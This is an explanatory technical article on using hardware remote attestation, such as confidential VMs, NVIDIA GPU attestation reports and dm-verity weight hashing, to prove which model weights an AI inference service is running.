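# Remote attestation of AI inference: using hardware to prove which model weights are running

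## What is remote attestation, and who needs it from an AI service?

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of its hardware and software state to a remote party, which checks it. A bank can use it to check another computer before transacting with it, and a company can use it to decide which laptops may join its network. For an AI service, it can show which program is running on a server that someone else controls. With some extra work, it can also cover the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make one model different from another. The weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

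Suppose an auditor tested a model last month and published the results. A customer who has read them now sends a prompt to the service that sells this model. Neither the customer nor the auditor can see the server, so they can't check whether the answer came from the weights that were tested. The response includes a model name, but the operator, the company that runs the service, writes that name. The operator may have switched to a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, or may answer one request in ten with a cheaper model.

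Some unofficial resellers seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes may later route its requests elsewhere. Unofficial resellers are also a poor guide to how the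 large official services behave.

Testing from outside is also difficult because honest providers serve the same model in many different configurations. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, because of the distribution of their outputs. But it also reports that a provider's system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text, can cause such tests to flag an honest provider. The tests are improving. *API-TAIL* (2026) held false alarms to 6.9% or less on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider swapped the model on a tenth of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. But whereas attestation examines the machine, *API-TAIL* scores the text by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model. The tester therefore needs a copy of that model,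 which outsiders don't have if the model is closed.

### Hashes, signatures and closed-off processors

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, which is often 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so 32 bytes can identify 140 gigabytes of weights. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data, recorded by hardware or by code that has already been measured.

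The holder of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key for that exact message. A certificate is a signed statement of who, or which chip, a public key belongs to. Manufacturers can link certificates in a chain, using a root key to sign the certificate for a second key, which is then used to sign the certificate for the key in an individual processor. Someone who starts with only the manufacturer's public root key can follow this chain to recognise a signature from any genuine chip the manufacturer has made.

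Remote attestation also requires a place where code can run without interference. On an ordinary server, the administrator can read and change everything in memory, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides the server among several virtual machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-protected environment that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) defines a TEE by two properties, isolation and remote attestation. The kind that matters most for AI services is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A CVM can run an ordinary operating system and model-serving software, so the operator doesn't have to rewrite either.

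### One attestation from start to finish

An operator wants to serve a model from a CVM, and a customer's software wants evidence about it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the basic pattern as measurement and comparison. With a check for freshness added, it runs like this:

1. The operator starts the CVM from an image, a file with the virtual machine's initial contents. The processor hashes those contents at launch. The result is the launch measurement, which stays fixed for as long as the CVM runs. In AMD's evidence the field is called MEASUREMENT, in Intel's MRTD.
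2. The verifier, the party or software that checks the evidence, picks an unpredictable random number (a nonce) and sends it to the CVM.
3. Software inside the CVM passes the nonce to the processor and asks for a quote. The quote contains the launch measurement and, in a field for data of the software's own choosing, the nonce. The processor signs it with its attestation key, a private key tied to the chip.
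4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root key, makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate on the way, and looks for its own nonce in the quote.
5. The verifier compares the launch measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects to see. A match means that a genuine chip started the expected image.

Without the nonce, the operator could record one good quote in January and send it to every customer for the rest of the year. The nonce prevents this, but a fresh signature can still cover old values, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference document of the body that standardises internet protocols. A quote signed one second ago may contain a measurement that the processor took at startup three weeks ago.

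For AI this is a practical problem, because a server normally reads the weights from disk after the CVM has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested inference, notes that a basic attestation report therefore doesn't cover the weights. Covering them requires a weight commitment, which is a short hash that changes if any byte of the weights changes, and measured code that enforces it. According to *AIR v1* (2026), a working draft for a possible internet standard, existing attestation frameworks cover the platform and its code but produce no evidence that ties a particular answer to a particular model and prompt.

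The launch measurement also depends on code that nobody measures. Birkholz and colleagues describe startup as a sequence in which each layer hashes the next before handing over control. Read-only code in the chip hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. A dishonest layer could report a false hash for the next one, so trusting any layer requires trusting all the layers before it. No earlier layer hashes the read-only code, so the verifier has to take the manufacturer's word for it.

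### The five roles, and who fills them

The same document by Birkholz and colleagues defines the roles that most of the literature uses, which apply to an AI service roughly as follows.

| Role | Task | Who fills it in AI inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The server: a CVM together with its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chips that sign | Intel or AMD for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |
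| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes to expect | The operator, a software publisher, or an auditor |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The customer's own software, or a hosted checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A user, an auditor or a regulator |

One party can hold several roles. The AI company Cohere documents both common arrangements for its own service. On AMD hardware, a proxy program in the customer's environment checks the evidence directly before it sends any data. On Intel hardware, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token, and the proxy only validates the token. The second arrangement leaves the customer less to do, but Intel then both vouches for the chip and checks the evidence from it.

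The list of roles omits the operator, the party whose claim is being checked. The operator runs the attester and very often supplies the reference values too. This does little harm when the software is public, because anyone can compute the reference value independently by hashing the published files, or by rebuilding them from source if the build is reproducible. If the software is closed, the verifier may have only a hash from the developer. Imamura observes that such a verifier can confirm that software with that hash is running, but not what it does.

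That limitation affects the customer in the opening case more than the auditor. An auditor who hashed the weights while testing them has an independent reference value. A later match shows that the service has loaded the same file, and the auditor knows from the audit how that file behaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) develops this into a design in which the benchmarks run inside a TEE, the published results include hashes of the weights and the code, and later users receive evidence that they are interacting with the audited model. A customer who has only the operator's hash can learn that the model is the same one as last week, which is useful, but not which model it is.

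### Keeping secrets and keeping the operator to its word

Much of the interest in TEEs for AI is about confidentiality. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual case. A model owner wants to hide the weights, a user wants to hide prompts and answers, and a service provider, typically a cloud company, hosts the computation and wants to assure the other two that it can't read their data. The model owner sends encrypted weights to the cloud and uses attestation to release the decryption key only to a machine whose measurements match the approved software. The model owner chose that software and has good reason to want the check to work, so the likely attacker is someone outside the model owner's business, such as a curious cloud administrator or a thief who has broken into the host.

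The operator of an AI service is the party most likely to lie about which model is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the deployer who misrepresents its model's identity as a separate kind of adversary, alongside the user who misuses a service. The operator picks the software image and decides which machine each request reaches. It may also own the building that houses the server, which allows physical attacks that a remote intruder could not attempt. Protections designed to keep data secret don't automatically prevent this kind of deception. Encrypting the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) makes it harder for a curious administrator to read the data inside, but it doesn't stop an operator from launching the wrong model.

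The goals overlap. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a private channel to a machine whose software forwards every prompt to an insurance company. A user who cares only about secrecy therefore still has to know what code the machine is running, but has much less need to know the weights. If the operator swaps one model for another inside the approved serving software, the prompt can stay as secret as before.

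Phala, which offers confidential AI services, lists TEE attestation, GPU attestation and the provenance of the weights as separate claims in its documentation, and describes the last as "not generally proven today". A customer can therefore receive valid evidence of confidentiality without learning which weights produced the response.

Some parties want proof of the model's identity for its own sake. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts confidential inference to make the scoring of applications for public money accountable. It points to a Microsoft Azure service whose published attestation policy names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Regulators may also want such proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses how a developer could prove facts about a workload to a regulator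 without revealing the weights, but concludes that this still needs research before it is good enough for governance on AI chips.

Ansari is more optimistic about attested inference, rating it "near-term", or about two to three years from use. The ratings measure somewhat different things. Ansari's is about whether the underlying products exist. They do, but the big providers have not decided to offer them. None of the four that Ansari examined (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) exposed attested inference through its model API. Ansari is much less optimistic that such evidence would hold up against a determined operator, and finds none of the twenty mechanisms in the study adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

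### Why the GPU needs a CVM beside it

GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic for large models and hold the weights in memory during inference. In 2024, NVIDIA made a confidential mode generally available, beginning with its H100 chip. In this mode, the GPU closes off part of its memory and signs an attestation report about its own firmware and configuration. The report does not identify the weights, so attesting the GPU alone does not prove which model is running.

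Attestation from the GPU alone can't prove which model weights are running, because a program on the CPU controls what the GPU runs. That program receives the prompt, reads the weights from disk, copies both to the GPU and issues the commands. The GPU's evidence would look the same whichever weights the program copied. Any evidence about the weights has to come from where the program runs, and a verifier can believe it only if the program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

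Keeping data secret can also require TEEs on both the CPU and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a possible design with a single TEE, in which only the accelerator holds the decryption key and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. In the other design, the program on the CPU handles the data in readable form before encrypting it again for the accelerator, so the CPU needs its own TEE. NVIDIA's confidential mode follows the second design, with the GPU's driver running inside the CVM and setting up an encrypted channel to the GPU.

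If a CVM used an unprotected GPU, the host could read the weights and prompts from the GPU's memory or tamper with the results, and the CPU's quote would still be valid. The verifier therefore needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the other parts and forwards it. The CVM is the natural lead attester because it already has a channel to the GPU and a connection to the outside. The verifier must then check signatures from two manufacturers, and it also needs some assurance that the GPU behind the second signature is the one attached to this CVM.

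## What does an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report contain?

An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report is a signed list of measurements of the chip's own firmware and configuration. A valid report shows that the chip is genuine and that it started with firmware NVIDIA approves. The report doesn't identify the model, but a verifier still needs it, because a hash of the weights taken inside the CVM is little evidence of which weights the GPU is running if the host can change them on the way to the GPU or after they arrive.

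NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the chip produces the report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They assigned a CVM one of the eight H100 GPUs in an AMD server. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, the program in the operating system that controls the GPU, to record what it exchanged with the GPU. They compared these records with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts. The firmware inside the GPU is closed-source, so they had to infer parts of the reconstruction.

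### From the factory key to the attestation key

An H100's identity is based on a private key stored in its fuses, microscopic links that NVIDIA burns permanently during manufacture. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every copy of the private key except the one in the chip. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the public key so that a verifier can recognise the chip. Anyone with a surviving copy of the private key could produce valid reports without the GPU, so the scheme depends on NVIDIA having destroyed all the other copies.

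When the GPU starts, several small processors on the chip come up before the parts that do the arithmetic. In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the order is roughly this:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only code, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards carry an external security chip that checks the same firmware a second time.
2. The driver, which runs in the CVM, puts two pieces of firmware into ordinary, unprotected memory: a loader and a resource manager. Both are for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The driver sends the FSP the loader's address, together with hashes, public keys and signatures.
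3. The FSP makes its own copy of the loader, checks the signature on that copy and lets it run.
4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts another security processor, SEC2, which closes off part of the GPU's memory and seems to produce the attestation report.

The FSP copies the loader from memory that the host can write to, then checks the copy's signature. If the host altered the loader before then, the check fails and the loader doesn't run.

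The evidence for the last step is weaker. An NVIDIA engineer stated the processors' order on the company's forum, but the handover from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues couldn't observe it. An NVIDIA talk also attributes attestation to the FSP, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2. A verifier has to trust both processors anyway, so it makes little difference to security which one performs attestation.

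The signature checks block firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but a remote verifier can't use them to learn which of NVIDIA's many signed versions started. The version matters because an older one may have a known flaw. To identify it, the verifier needs measurements of the firmware from the GPU, and the GPU needs a key to sign them.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key rather than directly with its fused key. It derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the fused identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Nertney adds that the GPU repeats the derivation at each full reset of the chip and that the derivation is deterministic. The same chip therefore gets the same attestation key each time unless the measured firmware changes, so a GPU running old firmware can't sign with the new version's key.

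### The encrypted session with the CVM

While the GPU is starting, the driver in the CVM also opens an encrypted session with it, using a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The encryption is necessary because the GPU is connected over PCIe, the server's standard link for add-in devices, and the host can read and change the traffic on it. The driver and the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret. Someone who records the exchange can't compute that secret.

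The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this one secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100: 6 for traffic with the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out of GPU memory. Each direction of copying has separate keys, as do ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel.

If the driver shuts down, these keys are lost. According to NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential GPUs (2025), the GPU then can't start a new session until someone resets it, which wipes the GPU. The host therefore can't open its own session with a GPU that still holds a customer's prompts or a developer's weights.

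### Sixty-four records and five certificates

Gu and colleagues extracted attestation reports from their H100 and found that each contained 64 records. Each record holds a measurement format, a size and a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. The report also contains the nonce supplied by the verifier's software, and the GPU signs the whole report with its attestation key.

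To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | What it covers | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's own root key | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | The GPU model (not an AI model) | The driver |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that signs for individual chips | The driver |
| Device identity | The fused key of this chip | The GPU |
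| Attestation | The key that signed the report | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own. Otherwise, a tampered driver could supply a fake root and a certificate chain built on it, and every signature in the chain would be valid.

NVIDIA may revoke a genuine certificate, for example because a key has leaked. The verifier therefore uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with an NVIDIA server whether each certificate has been revoked.

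The verifier now knows that a genuine GPU signed these 64 records, but it needs reference values to interpret the hashes. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. A wiki page from the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, lists example RIM identifiers, including one for version 535.104.05 of the driver for the H100's chip. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two matching manifests and checks their signatures through a separate certificate chain. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values in the manifests. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in a state NVIDIA expects.

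NVIDIA both vouches for the chip and supplies the reference values, which outsiders seem unable to compute. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked whether there was a way to reproduce the GPU's measurements without querying a GPU. The reply explained what the measurements cover but gave no way to reproduce them.

### Checks inside the CVM and checks at NVIDIA

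NVIDIA lets the software that performs these checks either run inside the CVM or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

| Step | Local verification | Remote verification |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a nonce and collect the report | Software in the CVM | Software in the CVM |
| Check the signature and certificate chain | Software in the CVM | NRAS |
| Check for revoked certificates | Software in the CVM asks NVIDIA's OCSP service | NRAS asks the OCSP service |
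| Get the expected values | Software in the CVM downloads NVIDIA's manifests | NRAS fetches the manifests |
| Compare measurements | Software in the CVM | NRAS |
| Give the result | Claims from software in the CVM | A token signed by NRAS |

Even "local" verification normally relies on two of NVIDIA's online services. Nertney mentions an option for machines with no outside connection, but warns that their stored revocation data may be out of date.

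In the remote workflow that Nertney describes, software in the CVM generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU. The software then sends the signed report, the certificates and the nonce to NRAS. NRAS stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same nonce for the same device. If the checks succeed, NRAS issues a signed token with an expiry time. The relying party checks the token's signature and then applies its own policy to the contents.

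A relying party should read the report's contents, not just the overall result. Nertney describes a policy step that lets the service accept a GPU even when some measurements don't match, if whoever sets the policy already knows about the difference. NVIDIA returns an overall token for the request and a separate, detailed token for each device, which allows closer inspection.

The two methods also differ in whom a customer connecting over the internet has to trust. With remote verification, the customer can check NVIDIA's signature on the token. With local verification, a program on the operator's server produces the result, and the customer can rely on it only if the CVM's own measurements cover that program. The customer could also ask for the raw report and certificates and verify their signatures on another machine.

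After a successful check, the GPU can move into what NVIDIA calls the ready state, a driver setting that records whether the system has passed attestation. A reply in the forum thread *Does H800 support HCC?* says the setting signals that the user is ready to do real work on the GPU, and that either the user or the verification software can set it. According to the operations guide, if someone sets it back to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load and only a reset of the entire virtual machine will fix it.

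Inside the CVM, the ready state helps prevent programs from sending data to a GPU that nobody has checked. It isn't evidence to an outsider that the GPU was checked, because if the user can set the state by hand, so can an operator who has skipped the checks. The customer therefore still needs to know what software the CVM is running.

### Firmware and configuration, but no model

A developer on NVIDIA's forum put the question directly in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, asking whether the report could identify the process, container or model that was executing in the GPU at a given time. NVIDIA's documentation of the verification results settles it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field that its current verification software and remote service can return about a GPU. There are 31 for each device, and they fall into a few groups:

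- whether the certificates are valid, unexpired and unrevoked, for the GPU and for both manifests
- whether the report's signature is good, its nonce matches and its firmware identifier fits the certificate
- whether the verifier found the right manifests, and whether the measurements agree with them
- the hardware model, a device identifier, and the versions of the driver and VBIOS
- whether secure boot is on, and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on

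The few remaining fields are administrative, such as the token issuer's name, or concern connections to switches between GPUs. No field holds a hash of the weights or the name of an AI model, a container or a process. The one field with "model" in its name refers to the GPU hardware.

The 64 measurements behind these fields don't identify the model either. According to the reply in the thread on driver measurements, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, none of which change with the model.

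A careful program requests the GPU's report before sending anything sensitive, so the GPU doesn't yet have the weights when it signs the report. Requesting another report after loading the weights wouldn't identify them, because the GPU would sign measurements of the same firmware and configuration. The nonce can differ because software outside the GPU chooses it, but the GPU signs whatever value it receives without checking what that value represents.

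The evidence doesn't cover the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. Despite its name, the "driver manifest" covers the firmware that the driver carries to the GPU. The developer who started the thread had compiled and loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module, and was surprised that the GPU's measurements still matched. The reply confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

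This is a serious gap if a verifier checks only the GPU's report, because the driver holds the session keys. A modified driver could leak them to the host, which could then read or replace the traffic to the GPU. The developer correctly concluded in a follow-up that CPU attestation has to cover the driver.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (2026), proposes a single result format for an Intel CVM with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Intel part includes registers that software can extend while running and a 64-byte field for data that the software chooses. The GPU part has no equivalent. It covers certificates, manifests and whether the evidence matches them, and the measured parts listed in the sample result are hardware configuration, fuses and firmware. A hash of the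 weights would therefore have to go in the Intel part.

### How the weights reach the GPU unchanged

The GPU's evidence can support the narrower claim that the GPU computes with the data the CVM sent it. That claim depends on how the GPU behaves in confidential mode.

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, and the CVM can't write directly into the GPU's protected memory. Data between them goes through a staging buffer, which is a stretch of shared memory that the host can also see. For the weights, it works like this:

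1. A program in the CVM reads the weights from disk and asks NVIDIA's software to copy them to the GPU.
2. The software encrypts them with a session key and puts the result in the staging buffer. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the encrypted data.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks the tag, and decrypts the data into protected memory.

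If the host changes a bit in the staging buffer, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails with an error. If the host saves an earlier transfer, perhaps containing another model's weights, and replays it later, it fails the same check because both ends count messages and use the count in the encryption.

Gu and colleagues couldn't fully confirm that weights take this path, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, is closed-source. By intercepting calls to an encryption library, they could see which session keys CUDA collected, but they couldn't follow the data through CUDA. They therefore call their account of how the weights travel reasoned speculation, though it fits NVIDIA's own description. On the paths they could inspect, they found that the bulk data was encrypted but some control information was exposed to the host.

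Once the weights are in protected memory, the host must not be able to write to that memory by another route. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks access to protected memory and to most registers. Gu and colleagues tested the registers on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches them, four bytes at a time. With the firewall on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but there is no public documentation of what they all do.

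Inside the GPU, the weights are unencrypted because the arithmetic units have to work on them. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nertney writes that NVIDIA considers it secure against common physical tools such as interposers. Confidential mode can be fast because the weights stay unencrypted there. In 2023, Nertney put encrypted transfers at about 4 gigabytes a second, so filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 20 seconds. After that, only prompts, answers and commands need to cross the link to the GPU, which computes at its normal speed.

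A host that could replace the GPU's program could change the answers without altering the weights. The session therefore has to protect the program code, its arguments and the instructions to start it, as well as the weights.

Together, the attested firmware and the encrypted session mean that the GPU uses whatever weights it receives from the CVM.

Kostal and colleagues stress that a combined result describes the system only at the moment the evidence was collected. Their design assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed afterwards, so the system has to block anyone from adding another GPU without a full new attestation. The device identifier in the report also doesn't show where the GPU is, so an attacker with physical access could use a report from a different machine.

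### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has released two generations since the H100's, Blackwell and Rubin. For a single GPU, the attestation scheme has changed less than the hardware.

Blackwell still relies on a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. Its boot order is more flexible than the H100's. Gu and colleagues inferred from the driver's code that SEC2 can now start the GSP, which the FSP did on the H100. They think this is part of a gradual move of security functions into SEC2.

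The larger change is that NVIDIA designed Blackwell to work with features of newer Intel and AMD processors that could make the staging buffer unnecessary. These features let a CVM give an attested device access to its private memory, while the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Using TDISP, the standard for managing such devices, would remove the extra copying and software encryption, along with the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something.

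Software support has been slower to arrive. In its release notes for the 580 driver series, NVIDIA still describes Blackwell's single-GPU mode as using a staging buffer, and says the GPU encrypts traffic between itself and external video memory. Gu and colleagues found the same staging-buffer limit in the notes for version 590, for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

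During the changeover, a verifier can tell which arrangement a GPU is using from a field in the format from Kostal and colleagues that states the purpose of the GPU's evidence. The field is set to the staging-buffer mode in the sample result, and the specification also provides for TDISP. The field describes how data reaches the GPU, but neither it nor the rest of the GPU's evidence identifies the data.

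For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises the same combination of confidential computing and device attestation. The main advance it advertises is protection across a whole rack of GPUs. Single-GPU mode allows only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, so a model too large for one GPU's memory requires a multi-GPU mode and evidence about the links between the GPUs.

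## How does a hash of the model weights get into the signed evidence?

Evidence about the weights has to come from the CVM, but its launch measurement is complete before the inference server reads them from disk. Two servers that start from the same image and load different models therefore have identical launch measurements.

Tinfoil has the startup measurements cover both the weight commitment and the code that enforces it, so a verifier who trusts that code knows in advance that the server can't load any other weights. Alternatively, the measured code can hash whatever weights it loads and add the hash to the evidence. The operator can then still load the wrong model, but the verifier can see the wrong hash and refuse to use the service.

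An operator could also build the weights into the virtual machine's image. Tinfoil decided against this because most of the image is the same for every model. It keeps one image and attaches the weights as a separate disk.

### Where a quote has room for a hash

A CVM's quote has several fields that can hold a hash of the weights, or a hash of something that contains it.

| Field | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Who sets it, and when |
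|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | The processor, at launch |
| Configuration field | MRCONFIGID, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA | The host, at launch |
| Runtime registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None | Software in the CVM, at any time |
| Data field | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | Software in the CVM, for each quote |

The host can be allowed to set the configuration field, even though it is the party under suspicion, because the value stays fixed once the machine has started and the processor signs it. If the host sets a different value, the quote won't match.

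A runtime register works differently from an ordinary variable, because software can add to it but can't overwrite it. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, a guide from a confidential-computing company, the registers start at zero. To add a hash *h*, software asks the processor to "extend" the register:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by *h*)

The register's final value depends on every hash added and on their order. Software can't remove a recorded hash without restarting the machine. The register holds only 48 bytes however many hashes are added, so the software also keeps a log of them. The verifier recomputes the final value from the log and checks that it matches the signed value. The two won't match if someone has deleted or edited a log entry.

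AMD's processors have no such registers. Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX* notes that the same result is possible on AMD but takes more work in software. According to Imamura, the usual substitute is a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip with extendable registers. It runs inside the CVM at a privilege level that protects it from tampering by the guest operating system or the hypervisor.

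### A root hash on the kernel's command line

dm-verity is a part of Linux that checks a read-only disk against a single hash. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. A tool first divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, packs those hashes into further blocks, hashes them in turn, and continues until only one hash is left. This is the root hash, and the structure is called a Merkle tree. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If a hash along the way doesn't match, the read fails and the program never receives the data.

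dm-verity has no way to tell whether the root hash itself is the right one. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that nothing beyond the root hash establishes authenticity, so it has to come from a trusted source. One option is the kernel command line, a string of settings that the kernel receives at startup. Microsoft mentions the initrd, a small temporary filesystem for startup, as another, and stresses that a launch measurement has to include the root hash in either case.

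How the command line gets into the evidence depends on the processor. Lit Protocol, which runs its own service in an AMD CVM, lists the inputs to AMD's launch measurement as the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initrd, the command line and the number of CPUs. Intel hardware splits the measurements across several registers. Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images*, from a confidential-computing network, lists the firmware under MRTD, the kernel under RTMR1, and the initrd and command line under RTMR2. Checking only MRTD on such a machine therefore doesn't verify the weights.

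To compute the expected values, the verifier needs the published firmware, kernel and initrd, the exact command line and the virtual machine's configuration. Phala provides a tool that does this for dstack, its software for running containers in CVMs. The tool downloads the operating system image, calculates MRTD and the first three runtime registers, and compares them with the quote. According to zkSecurity's audit, the hash on dstack's command line covers the operating system's files, but a hash of a weights disk can be included in the same way. The firmware may be harder to check independently if a cloud provider supplies it. In Google's cloud tutorial, *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the user compares MRTD with a value that Google has signed.

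The verifier then has to trust the firmware, the kernel and the startup code to set up dm-verity properly. The right root hash isn't enough, because some dm-verity options weaken the check. With `ignore_corruption`, for example, the kernel logs a corrupted block but still returns it to the program. The verifier also has to know that the inference server reads its weights from the verified disk. Otherwise an operator could attach the correct disk but load another model over the network.

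### Modelwrap, with numbers

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies this design to weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. It downloads a specific revision of a model, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums, and packs them into a read-only filesystem image. It then builds the hash tree over the whole image, so the root hash also covers the model's configuration files.

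Modelwrap uses 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, so a block can hold 128 hashes.

| Level | Hashes | Blocks needed to store them |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one hash per block of weights | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Root | 1 | None (32 bytes, stored elsewhere) |

The tree takes up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 gigabytes. That is just under 0.8% of the size of the weights, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. To check one block of weights from scratch, the kernel computes five hashes, one for the block itself and one for a block at each level of the tree. It doesn't need to read the other 34 million blocks of weights.

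In Tinfoil's current design, the root hash reaches the quote through an intermediate file. Tinfoil publishes a configuration file that lists the root hash, the software containers to run and the command that starts the server. The kernel command line carries the SHA-256 hash of this file. The sequence at startup is:

1. The processor measures the firmware, kernel, initrd and command line.
2. Startup code hashes the configuration file on disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
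3. The same code opens the weights disk through dm-verity, using the root hash from the configuration file.
4. It checks the attestation report of each GPU and aborts the startup if one fails.
5. The inference server starts and reads the weights. The kernel checks every block on the way in.

The server needs no changes because it can read this like any other disk. A dm-verity disk normally has a header with settings such as the size of the data and the salt, an extra value that goes into every hash. The host controls the disk and could alter the header. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* documentation (2026) explains that the startup code therefore ignores the header and derives these settings from values that the attestation covers.

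A model only has to be packaged once. This took Tinfoil 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model, just over 4 minutes for a 183-gigabyte model, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2, which is 554 gigabytes. The slowdown at startup is more noticeable. With nothing cached and a fast disk, loading took about 80% longer with verification. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. dm-verity does no further checks once the weights are in GPU memory, so inference runs at full speed, but dm-verity can't detect later changes to the weights.

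### Hashing the weights as the server loads them

The inference server can compute the hash itself, instead of having it fixed in advance. Imamura sketches this for a company that keeps its weights secret but runs open-source server software. The CVM's measurements cover the server, which hashes the weights it has loaded and puts the result in the quote's data field, in a runtime register or in a log. The verifier compares this hash with a reference value. The verifier also rebuilds the server from source to get the expected measurements, and trusts the reported hash because they have read the code that computes it.

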